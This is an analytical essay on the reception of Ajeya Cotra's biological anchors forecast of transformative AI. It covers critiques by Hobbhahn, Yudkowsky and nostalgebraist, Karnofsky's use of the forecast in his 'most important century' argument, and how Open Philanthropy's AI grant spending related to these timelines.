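| Halving time of compute price (years) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Model's computation relative to the brain's | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.1 times | 0.6 times |
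| Weight on lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Weight on short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
| Weight on medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
| Weight on long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Weight on genome anchor | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Weight on evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Median year | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 75th percentile | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 | 2058 |

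Hobbhahn thought a transformative model could run on less computation than a brain because people learn under constraints that do not apply to machines. A person cannot study many things in parallel or take in a large part of the internet, so the brain may have to be bigger to make up for the lack of data. His best guess for the model's computation is 1.5 orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. In her formula, a smaller model also has fewer parameters and needs less data, so the training requirement falls by about 2.7 orders of magnitude. With the medium-horizon trends, this change alone makes the forecast date about six years earlier.

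He also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. Her evidence came from image classifiers, and progress seemed faster in transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. Her figure also omitted better programming tools and the help that AI would give researchers. Only his assumption of slower hardware progress pushed his dates later. By December 2023 he thought that assumption was wrong, because he had ignored the lower-precision arithmetic that AI chips use, and his median had moved to 2030 or earlier.

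Hobbhahn also pointed out that Cotra used a probability distribution for the 2020 requirement but single fixed values for the rates at which computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve. This makes the model's forecasts too confident, including his own.

In the medium-horizon example, effective compute gains 1.4 doublings a year and the developer closes the gap around the start of 2042, ignoring the limits on growth. But the price of computation might halve every two years or every four, and the requirement might halve every 18 months or every three years. If both trends are fast, effective compute gains 1.67 doublings a year and the gap closes in early 2039. If both are slow, it gains 1.08 and the gap closes in late 2046. These dates span nearly eight years, even though the starting requirement is the same. The slow case moves the date further than the fast case does, so assuming fixed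 rates leaves out more of the late outcomes.

Hobbhahn was right about this, but the effect on Cotra's full forecast is probably modest, because the short-horizon and long-horizon medians already give dates more than 25 years apart. Fixed rates matter more to someone with a narrower range of estimates for the requirement, which may be why Hobbhahn made his personal forecast wider than his best guess.

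### Cotra's 2022 update

The written reviews by Shah, Roodman, Lin and Hobbhahn had little visible effect on Cotra's public forecast. Hobbhahn's essay came out after she had revised the forecast, and he said his disagreements applied to the revised version too. She credited the revision to colleagues and friends she had talked to, including Kokotajlo, Christiano, Davidson and the researcher Carl Shulman.

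In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that in 2020 she had put the chance of TAI by 2036 at about 15 percent, with a median of about 2050. Her updated forecast was 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. The rise from 15 to 35 percent by 2036 means she thought that what she had learned since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

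Her most important reason was a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most AI research might be enough, because the resulting systems could then help automate everything else. If human researchers would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, AI systems that sped up the field tenfold would get there in one year.

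One reader objected that AI research needs computers as well as people. If researchers spent half of a ten-year project waiting for experiments to run, making the human work ten times faster would cut the total only to five and a half years. How far this weakens Cotra's argument depends on how much AI researchers could achieve with small experiments, which was hard to judge in 2022.

The lower bar also made short training horizons more plausible. Cotra had previously expected that TAI would need the ability to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, and that training this ability would require long horizons. She had seen little evidence that training it now took less compute. But an AI that does AI research might not need this ability, since developers could train such a system on the huge amount of existing code. She also gave separate weight to simply scaling up language models to roughly brain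 size. Their horizon is about one second, whereas her short-horizon anchor had been centred on 32 seconds.

Other changes concerned the model's trends. Early AI products might attract more investment in research, and AI might do part of that research, so progress could be faster than in a simple extrapolation. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and AI systems had beaten forecasters' expectations on some tests. Cotra had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Correcting that makes the forecast date a little over two years earlier in the medium-horizon example.

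A finding about training data, by contrast, implied that TAI would arrive later. Cotra's formula assumes that the data needed to train a model grows with its number of parameters to the power of 0.8. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on the language model Chinchilla found that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters, so a brain-sized model would need more data than she had assumed. Some readers thought it strange that a more efficient way to train models should delay TAI, since developers could still use the old way. The delay arises because Cotra fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain. Someone who fixed its performance instead would conclude that TAI had become cheaper to train.

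Readers also questioned the shape of Cotra's new forecast. It gave TAI a chance of nearly 4 percent a year between 2036 and 2040, but only 1 percent a year in the following decade. Cotra replied that spending on training was rising unsustainably fast and would have to slow at some point if TAI had not arrived. One reader agreed that growth would slow, but said she would have to be fairly sure it would slow right around 2040 to justify such a sharp drop, since uncertainty about the timing would smooth the curve.

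Cotra was unsure how far to trust her own change of mind. She suspected she was updating too slowly, since a larger change would make her 2020 forecast look worse. But most of her friends already believed in short timelines, and for two years she had constantly heard that hers were too long and almost never that they were too short. She noted that most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have said they were too short, and that she should have been more curious about their objections.

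## The report in public arguments for transformative AI this century, 2021 to 2022

Cotra had asked readers of *Draft report on AI timelines* not to share it "in a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting only its charts, but she did not object to longer explanations. Filan's interview with her came out in May 2021 on his AI safety podcast, AXRP (2021), while the report was still a draft.

That August, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reproduced one of the charts in his summary for lay readers. He included several thousand words of explanation, so he arguably kept to the request. But he told readers they could roughly take the curves as the probability that someone develops TAI by a given year, whereas Cotra's curves show the probability that a developer can afford the computation. Karnofsky explained further down that a lack of suitable training tasks might also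 hold TAI back, but a reader who looked only at the chart would miss this.

### The "Most Important Century" argument

The summary was one of eleven posts in the "Most important century" series on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes. He argued that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity. He sets out the case in five steps in his overview, *The "most important century" blog post series*.

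He began with the distant future, arguing that advanced enough technology could produce a stable civilisation that spreads across the galaxy and lasts for billions of years. Such a civilisation might be wonderful or terrible. One route to it is through what he called digital people, conscious people made of software who could live in any virtual environment and copy themselves.

Karnofsky next argued that this future could arrive quickly. For most of history, more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. The loop broke about two hundred years ago, when extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could do scientific research would restore the loop, because resources could then buy more researchers. He named this kind of AI PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement".

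The third step is that someone will probably develop PASTA this century. Cotra's report supports this premise and none of the others.

In the fourth step, Karnofsky addressed the objection that all this is too wild to believe. If humanity has thousands of centuries, any one of them is unlikely to be the most important. He replied that people today live very early in a possible galactic history and during the fastest economic growth on record. He thought such considerations raised the starting probability that this century is the most important to about 1 in 1,000. His own estimate was still roughly a hundred times higher, so the specific evidence about AI had to account for the difference. In the last step, he argued that people today could influence the outcome but were not ready to.

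Karnofsky estimated probabilities for part of this chain. He gave PASTA about a two in three chance of arriving by 2100. If it did, he saw at least a 50 percent chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened too, he saw at least a 50 percent chance that whatever replaced them could build the stable galactic civilisation. Multiplying these gives at least about 17 percent, near the bottom of the 15 to 30 percent he gave for this being the most important century in one sense or another. Halving the PASTA estimate would halve that product. But someone could accept all of Cotra's work and still reject the conclusion, because the report has no bearing on the two 50 percent figures.

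### How Karnofsky chose his probabilities

In his 2021 post *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky compared forecasts from several sources, three of which gave probabilities for something like TAI.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's report | more than 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
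| Karnofsky's own forecast | more than 10% | about 50% | about two in three |

He called Cotra's framework the main factor in his forecasts but gave no weights. An equal average of the three sources would be a little under 40 percent by 2060 and about 57 percent by 2100, so he must have given Davidson's figures less weight than the others. He mostly used Davidson's figures to judge how surprising his forecast was before considering evidence about AI itself, and concluded that they were lower than his own "but not much lower". That is fair for 2036 but understates the gap for 2100, since raising Davidson's 20 percent to two in three means multiplying the odds by eight.

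Karnofsky also adjusted his forecast less formally for the burden of proof. He said he would be at least mildly surprised if nobody had developed TAI by 2060. On most topics he would translate that feeling into a probability of 60 to 65 percent, but here he lowered it to about 50 percent. Because the forecast was his judgement after reading the evidence, nobody could recalculate it from the table.

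In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022), Simon and Vasco examined whether Karnofsky's forecast followed from its sources. They fitted probability curves to the three source forecasts and combined them in several ways. The individual and combined curves put the probability of transformative AI at 8 to 25 percent by 2036, 11 to 42 percent by 2060 and 18 to 80 percent by 2100. Karnofsky's 50 percent for 2060 is above their range. They still judged it reasonable, because they had fitted the curves only to the 2036 and 2100 figures, and because the survey and Cotra's report both put 2060 near 50 percent.

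One of their methods gave more weight to sources with narrower curves, assigning 65 percent to Cotra's report, 30 percent to the survey and 5 percent to Davidson. This favours confident forecasts whether or not they are right. Simon and Vasco asked Karnofsky to state his own weights. They also counted six Open Philanthropy analyses among the nine main sources in his table. Karnofsky had disclosed that many of the sources came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run.

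### A bound on the date

Karnofsky wrote a follow-up for sceptics, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, in which he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build TAI through one enormous training run like the one Cotra modelled, and expected narrow systems to become gradually more general as they attracted money, data and attention. He thought a lack of training data could delay TAI for a long time, and a breakthrough in algorithms could bring it much sooner. Kokotajlo had defended the report by comparing it to climate models, but Karnofsky rejected the comparison because climate scientists try to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Cotra left out factors that would almost certainly matter.

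Karnofsky valued the report for its most demanding anchors, the long-horizon and evolution ones, which he treated as rough upper limits on the computation transformative AI could need. He argued that if developers can afford that much computation, computing power is probably no longer the obstacle, and researchers will have had decades and strong incentives to remove the others. He used this argument to say which forecasts he could sympathise with, and repeated it in a December 2021 reply to Yudkowsky.

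| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | 33–90% |

The bound holds only if the trends in spending, hardware and algorithms continue for decades, if the highest anchors are high enough for trial-and-error training to produce every essential skill, and if researchers overcome the obstacles that Cotra did not model.

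By her own figures, the first of these conditions is harder to meet than Karnofsky suggested. He wrote that by 2060 developers would be "swimming in compute", but on her central trends the median long-horizon requirement becomes affordable only in the early 2060s. If that anchor is right, the chance of having enough computation by 2060 is slightly below 50%.

Karnofsky wrote that by 2100 it would be affordable to do as many computations as all animals in history. But his summary for lay readers gave only about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100 under the evolution anchor, and even that depends on better algorithms. In Cotra's model, better algorithms can cut the anchor's median requirement from 10^41 FLOP to no less than 10^36. A 50 percent chance in 2100 therefore means that a developer can afford about 10^36 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of what evolution used. Karnofsky named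 better algorithms as a further reason to expect transformative AI by 2060, so he partly counted the same progress twice.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, because TAI may need far less computation than the highest anchors suggest. Cotra's full model gives a 78 percent chance that enough computation for TAI will be affordable by 2100. If TAI cannot arrive without it, Karnofsky's two-in-three chance of TAI this century implies about an 85 percent chance that researchers also solve everything else by then. That may well be right, since eighty years is a long time, but the evidence for it has to come from outside the report.

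The bounds for 2036 have less support. Simon and Vasco quote Cotra as saying that anything from about 2 to 45 percent could be defensible for that year. Karnofsky had little sympathy for figures below 10 percent, so his lower limit came from his own reading of the evidence. Ten percent was also the probability that had mattered most to Open Philanthropy since 2016.

Karnofsky's upper limit of 50 percent for TAI by 2036 excluded Kokotajlo, whose median was about 2032. Karnofsky set it there because TAI by 2036 seemed to need several uncertain things to go right together, including short training horizons and quick progress on training data. But he had also conceded that a breakthrough might remove the need for so much computation, and Cotra's model does not limit how soon that could happen. The bounding argument is therefore much better at ruling out very late dates than very early ones. Cotra's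 2022 revision to 35 percent by 2036 stayed within Karnofsky's range, even though her median moved ten years earlier.

### Where the caveats went

Max Roser, founder of the public data site Our World in Data, described the report carefully in an article also called *AI Timelines*, written in late 2022 and dated February 2023. He reported Cotra's estimate as "a 50% chance that a transformative AI system will become possible and affordable" by 2050, which distinguishes being able to afford TAI from having it. He noted that the report had remained a draft, that the medians she considered plausible ranged from 2040 to 2090, and that she had since moved her own median to a date ten years earlier. He also quoted her warning that estimates of the brain's computation are "conceptually fraught and empirically murky".

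Most of that care was lost when the World Economic Forum (2022) reprinted another of his articles, a short history of AI. A summary point above the reprint read "by 2040, there will likely be a transformative AI system" able to match the human brain, and presented this as Roser's prediction. The year matches Cotra's revised median, but the summary point changed her even odds to "likely" and didn't name her. It also used the brain as the level of ability the system would reach, whereas Cotra had used it to estimate how much computation would be needed to train such a system.

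Karnofsky sometimes simplified his own forecast too. His overview of the series introduces the third step with "PASTA looks like it will be developed this century", which sounds firmer than a two-in-three chance.

80,000 Hours made less direct use of the report. In the summary of its AI risk profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton (2022) expected "substantial progress in AI in the next few decades" but gave no year for TAI. His main estimate was a risk of about 10 percent that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He based this on other people's estimates and warned that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5 percent or well above 50 percent. Because the summary gave no date for TAI, it did not need Cotra's caveats about one, though she was among the many people Hilton thanked for reviews or comments.

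Well over a hundred later forum posts and comments link to *Draft report on AI timelines*. One is a September 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book for general readers on the moral importance of the long-term future. The link is evidence that people discussing the book used Cotra's work, but not that MacAskill relied on it.

### Reasons for a date, and how many sources agreed

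Cotra's report did little to change the date that readers of surveys would already have expected. Karnofsky's estimates of a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2060 and a two in three chance by 2100 are almost exactly the survey's figures. But survey answers were not based on a model, and they depended heavily on wording. In one survey that Roser described, researchers gave an average date of 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others were asked a logically similar question, when machines could fully automate every occupation, and gave 2138.

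People could check Cotra's argument piece by piece, and it explained how AI could have been unimpressive in 2010, impressive but limited in 2021, and transformative a few decades later. By her method, large models before 2020 were about the size of a honeybee's brain, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was slightly smaller than a mouse's. Karnofsky pointed out that people could test such comparisons. Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, had found that AI systems seemed able to match the most impressive honeybee abilities with about a thousandth of the computation. That suggests Cotra's estimated requirements were too high, although bees arguably do a wider variety of things than the systems Costa compared them with.

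Karnofsky admitted that no field of experts studied these questions and that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. He did not want to wait for a consensus, which might take decades to form, and hoped that publicity would attract critics who could find a fatal flaw. Publicity could also make the existing support look broader than it was. For example, a question-and-answer page, *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, gives Karnofsky's 2021 forecast in one list and Cotra's report in another. It describes him as a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and his entry does not mention that her report was the main basis for his forecast.

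The two also drew on some of the same people. In the series overview, Karnofsky credited a huge amount of his thinking to Shulman, Amodei and Christiano, all of whom had also influenced Cotra's report or her 2022 update. The surveys are better evidence of independent agreement, because two of the three that Roser used took place before Cotra posted her draft.

Suppose a reader starts with Davidson's 20 percent for TAI this century, then sees three forecasts, each three times as likely to appear if TAI is coming as if it is not. If the forecasts are independent, the reader should believe TAI is 87 percent likely. If all three repeat one analysis, the probability should be only 43 percent.

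## The dispute over whether the method could inform anyone, 2021 to 2022

Both figures depend on the assumption that each forecast is at least some evidence about when TAI will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) denied that Cotra's report provides any such evidence. The essay, published on 1 December, is a long imaginary conversation in which he argues with Moravec in 1988, an unnamed forecaster in about 2006 and Open Philanthropy in 2020, and gives each much the same answer.

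Yudkowsky claimed both that no date should come from a calculation like Cotra's and that her date was too late. His imaginary Open Philanthropy objected that if an estimate carries no information, he can't know that it errs in one direction. Yudkowsky conceded that the objection had some merit. He said that the method would tell people very little about arrival times, and that he based his view that her dates were too late on his own picture of AI, not on her calculation. He declined to give a median but admitted that his behaviour implied one well before 2050.

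The two claims lead to different decisions. Someone who thinks 2050 is too late can plan around an earlier date, while someone who thinks the calculation is worthless and has no better forecast needs plans that don't depend on a date.

### Brains, watts and computation

Yudkowsky wrote that the arrival of artificial general intelligence depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at that level of knowledge. Of these, only the available computing power can be read off a graph. He illustrated the problem with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would be destroyed without knowing the current minimum. Cotra's model likewise needs a starting value, its training requirement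 for 2020, and he thought she had no way of finding it.

Yudkowsky didn't think the brain's computation could show how much a machine would need for general intelligence, because machines use computation so differently. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects general intelligence to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that comparing computation seems more sensible than comparing power only because people know less about how brains use computation and how future machines would.

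Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, answered that he would take watts seriously if they had the same record as computation. He argued that AI performance had improved steadily with computation. AI systems had seemed roughly insect-like when they used about as much computation as an insect, and they had begun to succeed at vision and speech recognition as their computation came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.

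This is a good reason to measure progress in computation, but it doesn't show how much computation is enough. To estimate that, Karnofsky also has to assume that human engineers use computation roughly as well as evolution did, which he thought likely. Yudkowsky's objection requires the difference between engineers and evolution to be so large and unpredictable that the brain is no guide, even within a distribution more than 20 orders of magnitude wide. The comparison with watts doesn't establish a difference that large and unpredictable.

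### The record of earlier forecasts

Yudkowsky also cited earlier forecasts based on biology. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010. They did in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Around 2006 someone online estimated that evolution had performed about 10^43 operations and concluded that AI was a long way off. According to Yudkowsky, each new forecaster swapped one biological quantity for another and believed this had fixed the mistake.

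He also cited Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that people always predict strong AI is thirty years away. Cotra's forecast of 2050, published in 2020, fits this pattern exactly.

Several readers thought this history was unfair to Moravec. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, they pointed out that Moravec's date of 2010 applied to a supercomputer costing $10 million, and that he did not expect a $1,000 machine to be as powerful until about 2030. One found a passage in the 1988 book that put human equivalence 40 years away. Christiano, who was Cotra's fiancé and an adviser on the report, said anyone who calls a method a failure should say which method did better. Another commenter replied that people can show a method is broken without having a replacement. That is true, but the historical argument still needs a comparison, because a forecast can miss by twenty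 years and be more accurate than the alternatives.

Karnofsky thought Moravec's forecast had done impressively well compared with the usual view that human-level AI was nowhere near. But he was judging it against his own median of about 2060 for TAI. If TAI takes until 2150, the forecast did badly, so this defence could only persuade people who already expected TAI within decades.

Karnofsky had a better answer to Platt's law. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had used the report and reached medians of 15 years or less. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, fitted a line to past predictions, which implied a date more than 30 years away for a forecast made in 2020, or 25 years away when he left out predictions for after 2100. The law is a loose tendency at best. It would discredit the report only if Cotra had adjusted her inputs to reach a comfortable date. The inputs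 were uncertain enough to allow this, as Kokotajlo's much earlier date shows, but Yudkowsky offered no evidence that she did it.

### New methods and the direction of the error

Yudkowsky argued that the date was too late, since researchers rarely lose knowledge and look for the least expensive way to get a result. He expected that anyone who built general intelligence in 2040 would use a method unknown in 2021, rather than a more efficient version of Cotra's enormous training run. AI had changed this much before. The chess programs of Moravec's time searched through possible moves and had no large training phase. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 models because nobody had a standard way to get better results by training one much larger model.

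Cotra's model already allows for better algorithms by halving the computation required every two to three and a half years. Yudkowsky tested this rate against the past and found the result absurd. By his calculation, it implied that someone with the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat professional Go players in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much computation.

Cotra replied in the comments that her requirement for a given year is the computation that a large team of good researchers would buy if they had that year's knowledge, a few years to work and almost unlimited money. It does not assume that they would just run that year's programs on bigger computers. She thought such a team could have reached AlphaGo's level several years early with significantly more computation, though she was unsure how much more. This definition makes her rate more believable but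 harder to check, because nobody has run the experiment with such a team.

Chess offers a partial test. Christiano reported that with modern software, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship while spending about a fiftieth as much on computing as the winner did. With modern hardware, it could have spent less than a thousandth as much, so hardware had mattered more by this measure. But software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard, because faster machines alone could not bring the old programs up to it. Nobody has reached TAI yet either, so the chess result gives some support to Yudkowsky. A requirement stated in terms of 2020 methods could be astronomically large and then collapse when someone finds a better method.

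Shulman thought computation was still the best thing to extrapolate. It had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human effort in AI had grown by only a few, and many software advances had depended on better hardware. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each method improves with more computation up to some limit, and that new methods mainly raise the limit. If so, forecasters can use hardware to estimate when progress will come even though the methods keep changing, but only if researchers find the next method soon after the old one stops improving.

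Karnofsky pointed out that Cotra had discussed new methods in the report. She reasoned that by the time developers could afford the expensive route she described, someone would plausibly have taken it or found a cheaper one. This supported his earlier view that her calculation gave a soft upper limit on when transformative AI would arrive. He also noted that deep learning had dominated AI for nearly a decade, and he saw little reason to be confident that something else would replace it by 2040. In the passages he quoted, however, Cotra treated her results as a rough central estimate, because she expected delays that the model left out.

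For the estimate to be an upper limit, the expensive route also has to work, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He expected a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain to level off not very far beyond GPT-3. In Cotra's model, that view would shift much of the probability to the possibility that all the anchors were too low, to which she had assigned 10 percent. That shift alone would make the forecast date later.

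Yudkowsky's claim that 2050 is too late an estimate therefore depends on a new method that arrives soon and needs far less compute. In the medium-horizon example, immediately cutting the compute requirement a thousandfold would bring the date forward from about 2042 to 2035, ignoring the limits on growth. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to expect a reduction but did not estimate its size. He also said he knew far less about when the next method would come than about whether one existed.

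### When the report deserves a small update

In February 2022 Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He imagined a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space, extrapolates the growth of ships, and concludes that people will have spaceships once a ship is as big as the Moon. With a little fudging, the scientist arrives at a date of 2052. The scientist's mistake is to extrapolate size when spaceflight depends on learning how to build a rocket.

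Alexander thought AI differed in an important way, because computation can partly replace understanding. Someone with no idea how to design a mind could in principle rerun evolution, given enough computing power. Better ideas reduce the computing power needed, and Cotra's model accounts for this.

He decided that the report deserved some weight if human designs usually come within a few orders of magnitude of nature's efficiency and if new methods tend to appear once there is enough computation for them. He based the first assumption on a table comparing natural and human designs, though its estimates spanned five orders of magnitude and he doubted that they were stable. He took the second from Shulman. On those assumptions, he wrote, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it".

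These conditions support a broad range of dates much better than they support 2050. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* presents a similar view. It describes the report as a big step towards modelling what drives AI progress, but expresses doubt that the report should greatly reduce even a newcomer's uncertainty about the date.

The report gave Alexander little reason to change his view, because he already relied on a forecasting site's estimate in the 2040s and a survey's estimate in the 2060s, and Cotra's date fell between them. It was more useful to people who assumed that TAI was a century or more away. Karnofsky recommended it for much the same purpose, and agreed that it gave people who had short timelines on other grounds no positive reason to change their minds.

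This partly addressed one of Yudkowsky's complaints. Someone had been puzzled, even offended, that he did not let uncertainty about his own estimate move it proportionately towards Open Philanthropy's. He answered that uncertainty does not favour any particular date. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away is more spread out than Cotra's, but few people would call it modest, because it implies roughly a 99 percent chance of no artificial general intelligence in the next thousand years.

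### The dependence on cheaper computing

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had a different objection, which Alexander summarised in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026): the whole model was little more than the assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper. If it does so for long enough, developers can afford to meet almost any computing requirement, however strange the anchor behind it.

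Cotra estimated a 78 percent chance of affordable TAI by 2100, assuming that a dollar would eventually buy almost nine million times as much computation as in 2020. Nostalgebraist tried smaller improvements in her model. With an improvement of about 860 times, the chance fell to 52 percent. With no improvement, it was still 34 percent, because spending would keep growing and algorithms would keep improving. Each tenfold increase in computation per dollar added about six percentage points.

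Nostalgebraist's doubts about hardware progress matter much less for 2036, the date that concerned Open Philanthropy most. They were mainly about gains beyond the first 144-fold improvement, which Cotra's trend reaches in about 2038. At her rate, computing becomes only about 84 times cheaper between 2020 and 2036. Hardware progress would have to slow down well before 2036 to undermine the estimate for that year.

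In 2026 Alexander compared the assumption of continued hardware progress to other background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth. This comparison is too generous, since Cotra herself considered her hardware forecast unclear after about 2040.

Nostalgebraist also warned readers about Cotra's thinly researched forecast of algorithmic progress. This objection matters more for decisions because it affects early dates as well as late ones. In the medium-horizon example, again ignoring the limits on growth, the date moves from about 2042 to 2036 if the requirement halves every year instead of every two, and to about 2045 if it halves every three. Weak evidence about algorithms is therefore a reason to widen the forecast in both directions, though Alexander concluded in 2026 that Cotra's rate had been far too slow.

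### What people did afterwards

The exchange changed few minds. Alexander noticed that the comments on Yudkowsky's essay were mostly negative, even though Yudkowsky had founded the site. Yudkowsky said that reading the report had not changed his estimate at all. Modellers such as Hobbhahn continued to adjust the inputs, and Cotra kept her framework in her August 2022 revision.

Alexander could not see what funders would do differently if they accepted an earlier date. AI safety did not have promising 30-year research programmes competing for money with 5-year ones. He thought anyone who had either kind could quickly get a grant of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

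Karnofsky announced no change to Open Philanthropy's priorities. In the discussion below his reply, he said he often acted as though there were 10 to 15 years left, partly because he thought his work would matter most if that were true. The method had informed him, though in the direction Yudkowsky thought was wrong. He said Cotra's report had lengthened his timelines by showing him weaknesses in some arguments for short ones.

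One commenter doubted that developers would have suitable data and training environments, an objection Karnofsky found stronger than Yudkowsky's main points. Language models could learn from a huge supply of existing text, but nobody knew whether text contained enough information to teach a model everything TAI would need. Karnofsky expected developers to put much more effort into this problem once computation was plentiful, and thought several decades would probably be enough to solve it.

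Yudkowsky advised adopting a general policy that does not depend on more than two years' warning, while Karnofsky's working assumption left room for projects that take a decade to pay off. Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2025 with an accusation about the effect of long timelines on Open Philanthropy's funding.

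## Grants and the pace of spending, 2021 to 2024

Open Philanthropy's budget for AI risk did not follow Cotra's forecast in any obvious way. Its AI grants appear to have fallen in 2023, just after she shortened her median timeline by ten years. Staff said they had to be more selective mainly because Meta's share price had fallen and FTX had collapsed. Dustin Moskovitz, their main funder, had made much of his fortune at Meta, and FTX's charitable fund had paid for similar work.

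The forecast could also have influenced what Open Philanthropy funded and how quickly it planned to spend down its capital. Its 2022 grants show a strong interest in data about AI progress, but its main public explanation of its spending rate does not mention an AI timeline.

### Commitments that came before the report

Open Philanthropy had made several of its largest AI commitments before Cotra posted her draft. It started funding AI safety in 2015. It gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. These two grants total $85 million, more than it seems to have awarded for AI risk in all of 2022.

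Open Philanthropy's training programmes also started early. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists about $2.3 million for each of the 2019 and 2020 classes, but only $1 million for 2021 and $1.8 million for 2022. The research training programme now called MATS received its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of students connected with Stanford.

Cotra's report cannot have caused any of this, though it may have helped staff justify continuing a bet they had already made.

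In those years the organisation also had trouble finding things to fund. Berger and Oehlsen recalled in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that there were few obvious ways to improve the outcome of TAI. They quoted Muehlhauser, who in 2020 could not tell whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or just move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. A better estimate of when TAI would arrive would not have answered that question.

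### What the organisation spent each year

The available yearly figures come from counts with different scopes. A list of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants includes 47 for AI risk. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives totals for 2023 and 2024 from the grant database. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives figures for technical research alone.

| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
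|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $72 million | The 47 listed AI risk grants |
| 2023 | $46 million | AI safety grants in the database |
| 2024 | $64 million | AI safety grants in the database |
| 2024 | $46 million | Technical safety research only |
| 2025 | $157 million | Technical safety research only |

The 2023 figure is probably too low. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an October 2024 count from the same database, found $43 million in 2023 for technical research alone, excluding the testing of AI systems. If the 2023 figure were right, that would leave almost nothing for policy. According to *Historical EA funding data* (2025), Open Philanthropy publishes some grants late and others never. Open Philanthropy's total for AI risk rose from more than $370 million in May 2024 to more than $450 million a year later, which suggests it was adding about $80 million a year.

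Spending probably dipped in 2023 and then recovered, but it is unclear how far it fell. For comparison, 80,000 Hours estimated that donors in effective altruism spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. An early trend line in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* showed the yearly total growing by about $9 million a year, though the line explained only 40 percent of the variation. A few very large grants can easily change a single year's total.

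In 2022, three Open Philanthropy awards made up more than half of the money: $14.5 million to a group of projects on aligning deep learning systems, $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends and their effects, and $10.7 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety organisation. Open Philanthropy also gave $4.8 million for policy work to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and about $5 million to MATS through four grants.

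The MIT grant is the closest of these to the subject of Cotra's report. Together with nearly $2 million for Epoch AI, it made up about a fifth of the year's AI money, and both grants funded research on how AI was progressing and what it would do. Cotra's work had shown how little data there was on hardware and algorithms, and this may well have encouraged the grants. But the link is an inference from their subject, and Open Philanthropy had reasons to want such data whatever it thought of her anchors.

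Other 2022 grants paid for the slow educational work that Cotra had associated with TAI being far off. Open Philanthropy gave $4.7 million to the European Summer Program on Rationality and $6.8 million to the Atlas Fellowship, which ran scholarships and a summer programme for students. Altogether it spent about as much on growing the effective altruism community as on AI risk. These grants make it hard to infer a single expected date for TAI from the pattern of spending. They do not show that staff expected TAI to be far off, since the same programmes might also find people who could contribute within a few years.

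By 2024 the technical grants had shifted heavily towards evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* put 68 percent of that year's technical money into evaluations, with other technical funding on course to fall from $62 million in 2022 to $11 million. The count relied mostly on grant titles and missed some late awards, as it had found only $28 million by October and the final technical total was $46 million. But the shift was real. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported about $25 million for better tests of AI agents.

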